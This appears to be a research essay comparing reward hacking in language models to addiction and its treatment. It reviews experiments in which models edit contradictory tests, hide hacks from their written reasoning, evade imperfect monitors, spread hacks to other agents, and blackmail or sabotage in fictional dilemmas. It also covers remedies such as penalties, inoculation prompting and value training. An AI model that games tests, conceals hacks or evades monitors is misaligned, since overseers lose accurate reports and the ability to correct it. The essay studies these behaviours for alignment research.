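The best evidence that an internal state affects reward hacking concerns failure rather than reward. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had three models write stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data. Some tasks went well and others badly, but the stories did not say so outright or use emotional words, and none involved cheating. The researchers call the average difference in activations between the two kinds of story the "task badness" direction.

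As a check, the researchers told the models that a fix had failed its tests for the Nth time and that the test run had taken M seconds. Task badness rose with the number of failures, levelling off at about ten failures, but did not rise with the number of seconds.

They then gave Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks whose tests contradicted one another, so it could pass only by cheating. In the ten turns before the model first edited the tests, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. No particular level triggered cheating, since 73% of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

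The researchers also steered the model on two of these tasks. The dose in the table is a fraction of the overall size of the activations.

| Dose of task badness | Cheating on the first task | Cheating on the second task |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | – |
| −0.375 | 10% | – |
| −0.25 | 39% | – |
| −0.125 | 83% | – |
| 0 | 97% | 41% |
| +0.125 | – | 75% |
| +0.25 | – | 87% |

The 0% is misleading because the model often misread its results at that dose. In 13 of 20 runs, it reported that a test had passed just after being told it had failed. At −0.25, its scores on general ability benchmarks were stable and it still recognised that the tests were contradictory, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer.

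At the same dose of −0.25, subtracting desperation reduced cheating from 97% to 64%, subtracting nostalgia reduced it to 83%, and subtracting a random direction had no effect. Some of the reduction may therefore come from disturbing any emotional direction, but most of it seems specific to task badness. The doses were about ten times as large as the natural rise before a hack, so natural changes in task badness probably explain only part of the cheating.

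Results in the other two models were mixed. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting task badness cut cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not increase cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, steering both raised and lowered cheating on one task but had no effect on another, whose instructions didn't make clear whether the shortcut was forbidden.

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, produced a similar state without steering. They rejected an earlier Gemma model's answers seven times, then gave it a chance to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved in 65% of cases, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Activations linked to frustration and desperation predicted when it would misbehave. But steering the model towards desperation did not reproduce the increase, perhaps because the steering was weak. They cite an experiment by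 Sofroniew and colleagues in which steering another model towards desperation raised reward hacking from 5% to 70%.

### Relief or wanting

Task badness resembles the distress in opponent-process theory more than it resembles incentive salience. It builds up with failure, and about a third of it overlaps with emotional directions such as desperation and shame. Subtracting this emotional part alone reduced cheating to 33%, while subtracting the rest reduced it only to 70%. After Qwen cheated, task badness fell from a peak of 6.5% to 0.8% by the end of the run, but it stayed at 5.6% in honest runs that kept failing. Incentive salience should rise sharply when the model sees a cue for the hack, such as a test file it can edit, even if its work is going well.

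The fall in the signal after cheating does not show that the model cheated to get relief. Passing the tests ends the reports of failure, so a signal that only tracked those reports would fall too. A planner could also turn to cheating without distress. If it valued an honest pass at 1 and a dishonest one at 0.3, it would cheat once it thought the chance of an honest pass was below 30%.

The steering results are hard to explain by planning alone, because Qwen recognised the contradiction in the tests at every dose from −0.25 to +0.25, while the amount it cheated changed greatly. But a model that fully expected honest fixes to fail would have little reason to keep submitting them. Steering may have made Qwen more hopeful that an honest fix would work without changing what it wrote about the tests.

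Relief and "wanting" can also work together. Task badness grows during a run and falls after success, so it could strengthen "wanting" for a hack, much as hunger raises κ for food cues. Unlike sensitization, this effect would not carry over to a new conversation without the history of failure.

### Separating prediction from motivation

To be comparable to the experiments behind the κ model, an experiment on a language model would need to change a candidate signal after learning, confirm that the language model's predictions stayed the same, and test whether its pursuit of reward changed.

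Researchers could train a model on office tasks in which a blue symbol marks a shortcut worth 1 point and a green symbol marks one worth 3. The model could instead take an honest action, which would earn a different number of points each time. The most points it will give up to take each shortcut measures how strongly that shortcut's symbol attracts it. If the model only maximises points, it will give up at most 1 point for blue and 3 for green.

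The researchers would then freeze the weights, stop showing the model its points, and steer the candidate signal only while the model reads a symbol. In separate copies of the conversation, they would ask how many points each action earns and have the model bet on its answers. If the model still predicts 1 and 3 points but now gives up 2 and 6, the signal has doubled each symbol's pull without changing its predicted value, as a κ of 2 would. If it gives up 2 and 4 instead, the signal may have added a general preference for shortcuts. The additive form of the κ model could produce the same result, so the experiment would also need shortcuts with no symbol, which a change in the pull of cues should not affect.

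| Predicted points | Points given up | Likely role of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Change to match | Prediction |
| Stay the same | Rise for marked shortcuts only | Motivation |
| Stay the same | Rise for all shortcuts | General readiness to take shortcuts |
| Become erratic | Become erratic | General damage |

The steering should be no stronger than the signal's natural variation, and steering by the same amount in a random direction should have no effect. The researchers should also check the predictions with a probe, because a model's stated prediction may differ from the one that guides its choice.

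Liking must be measured separately from wanting, when the reward arrives. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* proposes several measures of "functional pleasure and pain" in language models. It reports that models try to end bad experiences, but this behaviour is a form of pursuit, so it could not be used to measure liking here.

Jhaveri and colleagues describe a related experiment by Berg and Kaiser, which suggests that internal signals can affect choice. When Berg and Kaiser changed only a model's internal representation of good or bad feeling, its later choices followed the change. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) traced this effect through the training of one model. The effect grew markedly when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and shrank slightly after reinforcement learning. However, a model could treat such a signal as information about which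 option is better. To check this, an experiment would also have to measure the model's predictions.

A version without steering would be closer to the salt experiment. After training, researchers could reject the model's answers on an unrelated task and then offer the marked shortcuts. Jhaveri and colleagues already used most of this design but did not measure what the model expected to gain from the answer key.

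## What treating and preventing addiction suggests for training

Addiction is among the hardest mental disorders to treat. Most patients relapse within ten years of successful treatment, according to Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner, who looked for an AI counterpart to each common treatment. Some of these counterparts, such as a support group for AI systems, are only thought experiments. But researchers have tried remedies in training that resemble punishing lapses or strengthening a patient's other goals, and have proposed one that resembles a safer substitute drug.

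### Paying people to abstain

Contingency management rewards patients for each urine sample that shows no drugs. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* (Regier and Redish, 2015) describes two versions, both of which reduce drug use. In one study, the first clean sample earned a voucher worth $2.50, and the vouchers grew to about $16 by the end of the first month. In other programmes, a clean sample earns a prize draw, typically with a 68% chance of winning $1 and a 0.4% chance of winning $100. Fewer than 7% of draws win more than $1, and the average draw is worth less than $2.50.

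The usual explanation is that the reward raises the price of the drug, because a patient who uses loses the voucher. Regier and Redish tested this with a demand curve, which gives the amount people take, Q, at each price, C:

Q = L × C^b × e^(−aC)

L sets the overall level, and a and b set the shape. A 1% rise in price changes consumption by about (b − aC)%, so the same percentage rise reduces consumption more when the drug is already expensive.

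The curve came from regular cocaine users who said how much they would buy at different prices. Regier and Redish assumed that patients had been spending $99 a day, or about 20 units at $5 each. Losing a $2.50 voucher adds about $0.13 to the price of each unit, which should change consumption by 1.6%. Losing a $16 voucher adds about $0.82, which should change consumption by 17%.

The curve predicted too small an effect in 21 of 27 studies of contingency management, and the median prediction was 43% of the observed effect. Some of this gap may have other causes. The curve describes one group of cocaine users, while the studies included people with alcohol problems, and programmes often combine the payments with other treatment.

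Regier and Redish suggest that the voucher also prompts deliberation. A person may take a drug out of habit or in response to a cue, but has to compare the options when choosing between the drug and a definite prize. They cite experiments in which animals could switch what a single lever delivered, and the alternative reward had to become 100 to 1,000 times larger before the animals took much less cocaine. Rats offered two levers, in contrast, readily chose saccharin over cocaine. This evidence is weaker than it looked in 2015, because Vandaele and colleagues later found that choosing between two levers can also become a habit.

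A definite reward may also lose less of its value with delay. People discount €35 due next month less steeply if it is to spend on holiday in Paris. Prize programmes keep their prizes in a cabinet where patients can see them, and one such programme reduced drug use although its rewards were worth less in total than those of a voucher programme that failed. On this account, payment should help people who want to quit but lose control when they encounter a drug cue. It should help less if someone's planning is faulty, for example because they are wrong about how the drug will affect them.

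### Charging for an exploit

Developers can make a hack less rewarding by subtracting points for it. In Metoyer's experiment, a penalty of 0.1 kept small agents from failing their task, while a penalty of 0.01 had little effect. With GRPO, the effect of a penalty depends on the other attempts in the group. The table shows the advantage of a single hack in a group of eight, where a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0.

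| Charge for the hack | Hack's advantage if the other seven attempts fail | Hack's advantage if four others are honest passes and three fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 2.65 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 2.65 | −0.13 |
| 1.5 | −2.65 | −1.61 |

If every honest attempt fails, a penalty below 1 on the hack changes nothing, because the hack still scores highest and GRPO divides by the spread of scores. A reward of 0.3 for each honest failure would not help either, since the hack would still score highest. But if the model can sometimes do the task honestly, a penalty above about 0.43 starts to weaken the hack.

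Contingency management and penalties for reward hacking both work better when there is a good alternative to the drug or the hack. This suggests starting with tasks the model can sometimes solve without hacking, and introducing harder ones later. The comparison is less useful for deciding how large a penalty should be, because a small voucher has more effect than its monetary value predicts, while a small penalty in GRPO may have none.

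The closest equivalent to prompting deliberation is a reminder in the prompt. GPT-6 Astra nearly stopped cheating on CheatBench when told not to, although the reminder carried no reward or penalty. Researchers could test Regier and Redish's idea more directly by giving agents a specific alternative, such as a command for reporting that a task is impossible, and comparing its effect with a general reminder to be honest.

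Both remedies need a reliable test. A clinic can test urine for drugs, but a monitor may miss a reward hack. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) considers agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still increases their reward on average, training can favour agents that treat the rule as an obstacle and ignore it as evidence of what their designers intended.

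Suppose a hack earns 1, the penalty for getting caught is 2, and honest work earns 0.2 on average because it succeeds 20% of the time. If the monitor catches half of all hacks, a hack earns 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 on average, less than honest work. If the agent learns to evade the monitor and the detection rate falls to 30%, a hack earns 0.4 on average, twice as much as honest work. Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe.

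Dividing by the standard deviation can keep a larger penalty from making up for a low detection rate. When the other seven attempts fail, an undetected hack has an advantage of 2.65, and a detected one has an advantage of −2.65 whether it scores −1 or −100. The monitor would have to catch more than half of such hacks before training weakened them on average.

### Punishing what a model admits

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

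During the run, hacking-related wording became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen from 89 to 80, a much smaller decline than the 61% drop in wording suggests.

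In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. It is weaker evidence that the penalty increased hacking, because training with a faulty grader can increase hacking even without a penalty.

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner describe a similar problem on psychiatric wards, where doctors learn to rely on what patients do and what others report, because patients often lie when they can gain from it. Contingency management likewise pays for a clean sample, whatever the patient says. Similarly, developers should reward or penalise the work, not the reasoning, so that the reasoning remains useful as evidence. The mechanism is different because a patient who hides a relapse usually intends to mislead someone, while Google's penalty could make certain words less likely without the model intending anything.

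A model's reasoning may not be candid even when the reward doesn't depend on it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train four open models on hard programming problems. The grader had three known weaknesses, one of which let a program stop the tests early and report success. No part of the reward favoured concealment. When the models had learned about these weaknesses from documents in earlier training, their reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of hacks by the two Qwen models and nearly all of those by the Llama and Gemma models.

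In other runs, the prompt described the weaknesses and sometimes prohibited using them. Prohibiting their use delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it. One Qwen model could still identify the exploits as hacks, yet described its own use of them as a way of preventing hacks.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

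### Permitting hacks during training

When a model is told not to hack but does so anyway, training rewards the disobedience as well as the hack. Inoculation prompting avoids this by telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable, or even asking for it. Developers remove this instruction before people use the model. The hack still earns reward, but it is no longer disobedient, so training is less likely to also strengthen dishonesty or sabotage. In MacDiarmid's experiment, this kept hacking from leading to other misconduct.

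*Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a less favourable account of the evidence. It points out that MacDiarmid's models still became somewhat misaligned when trained with inoculation prompting, and still hacked after training. Claude Opus 4.6, which was probably also trained this way, hacks on impossible tasks.

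The effect could wear off during training, too. If every prompt permits hacking, a model that ignores the permission and hacks everywhere gets as much reward as one that hacks only when permitted. Che and Wu's models similarly ignored a display when it contained no information they needed. Developers could make the instruction matter by permitting hacking in some tasks and penalising it in others, but they would need to detect hacks in the tasks where they penalised them.

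The nearest medical comparison to inoculation prompting may be a prescription, which gives someone permission to take a drug. People prescribed opioids for pain develop problems far less often than people who try heroin. But a prescription also changes the dose, the setting and the kind of person who takes the drug, so the difference can't show that permission protects anyone, and it adds little to the case for inoculation prompting.

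### A safer thing to want

Methadone and buprenorphine are opioids that doctors give to people whose addiction is too severe for abstinence to be realistic. Patients take them by mouth and feel less euphoria than they would from heroin. They also bind more tightly than heroin to the brain's opioid receptors, so heroin taken afterwards does not have the desired effect. The treatment aims to reduce harm, including the crimes people commit to pay for drugs. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner ask whether developers could likewise offer an AI system a less harmful substitute for a dangerous goal.

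Redwood Research similarly proposes that developers teach a model, before reinforcement learning, to want a high score on its current task. If the model later hacked a faulty grader, training would strengthen this fairly harmless motive instead of a desire for power or a habit of deceiving people. Redwood calls the motive a "spillway" motivation, after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam.

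When the model is in use, developers would promise it full marks whatever it did, as long as it did nothing dangerous. A model that expects a score of 0.2 from honest work and 1 from a hack expects to gain 0.8 by hacking, but if it expects 1 either way, it has nothing to gain from hacking and its other motives can determine what it does. The promise works only if the model believes it, so developers would also train the model to trust what they say about its score.

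Redwood lists several ways this could go wrong:

- Teaching a model to want a high score might make it hack earlier and more often in training.
- The desire for a score might replace the model's better motives, leaving little to guide it once it has full marks.
- A model that learned to work hard for a score might stop trying when the score is guaranteed.
- A model with one clear goal might scheme better than a model with a collection of separate bad habits.

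Redwood was still running its first experiments when it published the proposal.

The comparison with methadone helps explain the idea but also exposes a weakness. Methadone treats a craving that already exists, while a spillway would create one in advance. Methadone also blunts the effect of heroin, whereas a promise of full marks leaves the hack as effective as before. Leon Lang, who reviewed Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner's post, raised another problem with substitutes. An AI that wants the real thing might see people who try to satisfy it with something else as "misaligned humans".

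Redwood compares the spillway motive to hunger, which a meal satisfies. "Wanting" in addiction is often different, because a single dose can trigger more drug use. Developers would therefore need to test whether promising full marks reduces hacking. As Redwood acknowledges, the promise would not stop a habit that runs without any desire for a score. o3 cheated in METR's evaluations when there was no reward to gain. This could reflect such a habit, but o3 might also have been trying to score well.

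### Strengthening the competing goal

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner consider a patient's own wish to stop essential to recovery. In one form of motivational interviewing, a therapist gives the patient cards naming values such as love, honesty and success. The patient picks the most important ones and explains why they matter. Sooner or later, these values conflict with continued drug use.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that explaining reasons also helps in training. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. They then trained it on different sets of examples.

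| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with the AI also explaining its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice resembled the test least, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. It also led to better results on a broader set of alignment tests. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this last step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

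In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found the same problem with narrow training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people after training on dilemmas like those in which it had done so, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. The team's better methods reduce this problem, but Lindsey's remark suggests they have not solved it.

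The experiments were also closer to educating someone who has never used a drug than to treating an addiction, because the new values did not have to overcome a learned pull toward misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether rewards in earlier training had encouraged the blackmail and concluded that they mostly had not. They concluded instead that the model's safety training had covered few situations in which it acted as an agent, so it drew on text about AI systems in its training data, including science fiction. Later reinforcement learning improved the model's behaviour even without the new documents, so the new values did not have to withstand training that rewarded misconduct.

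A harder test would give one copy of a model the advice training and another copy unrelated training, then reward both for hacking. If the first copy hacked less or started later, the competing goal would have counteracted the learned pull toward hacking. Researchers could also give the advice training to a model that already hacked, which would be closer to treatment.

### The influence of other agents

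A patient's social circle also affects recovery, and programmes such as Alcoholics Anonymous try to replace a drug culture with a culture of recovery. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner suggest that AI systems could similarly monitor one another for signs of misalignment, if most of them are aligned.

Hu and colleagues tested how agents influence one another when they share code. They showed coding models ten programs written by a Qwen model that had learned to hack, all of which had passed the faulty grader, and then gave the models different problems to solve. Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 85% of its own programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, and GPT-5.5 in only 0.4%. When models passed their programs along a chain, hacks generally made up a smaller share as honest solutions were added. On hard problems, where models found few honest solutions, hacking often persisted after the original hacker had left.

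The models may have just copied what looked like useful testing code, so the result does not show that hacking became attractive to them. The result still supports choosing an agent's examples carefully. Having agents review code also reduced hacks in the finished work, but separate reviewers sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

### Closing exploits and restoring earlier weights

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner consider limiting access and advertising to be the most promising forms of drug prevention, especially for young people. Developers can similarly limit a model's access to an exploit by repairing the grader before the model first earns reward from it. If they wait until the model hacks in every attempt, GRPO will have no honest attempts to strengthen after the repair. Hiding the payoff, as Che and Wu did, removes a cue, but the habit is still there when the cue returns.

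Hu and colleagues built a stricter grader that blocked all three of their exploits. It ran each solution in a separate process, called the function directly and compared its answers as text. They used this grader only to check the results, so they did not measure how well it would prevent hacking in training. Most of the Qwen models' passes on the stricter grader came from programs with the test answers written into them, so training with it could have replaced the three exploits with this one.

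When prevention fails, developers can restore the weights saved before the hacking began, which removes the habit completely. Doctors can't do the same for addiction, and sensitization can last for years after someone's last dose. Restoring the weights also erases everything else the model learned after that save. If hacking began at update 40 and the developers noticed it at update 90, they would lose 50 updates. Silent hacks make it harder to find when the hacking began.

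Restoring an earlier model's weights without fixing the grader would only delay the problem. If that model hacked once in a thousand attempts and each update used 64 attempts, the first new hack would appear after about 16 updates on average.

Developers can also steer a model by changing its internal activity, which Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner compare to anti-craving medication. One such medication, naltrexone, blocks the brain's own opioids, which enjoyable activities release, as well as drugs. Steering can have similarly broad effects. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted enough "task badness" to stop Qwen from cheating, the model began to misread its test results.

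Remedies are easier to compare in models than in patients because models can be copied. Researchers could train a model until it hacked reliably, then penalize some copies for hacking, train others on ethical advice, and leave the rest untreated. Once each copy had stopped hacking or completed a fixed number of updates, they could restore the original cue and count how many attempts the copy took to hack again.
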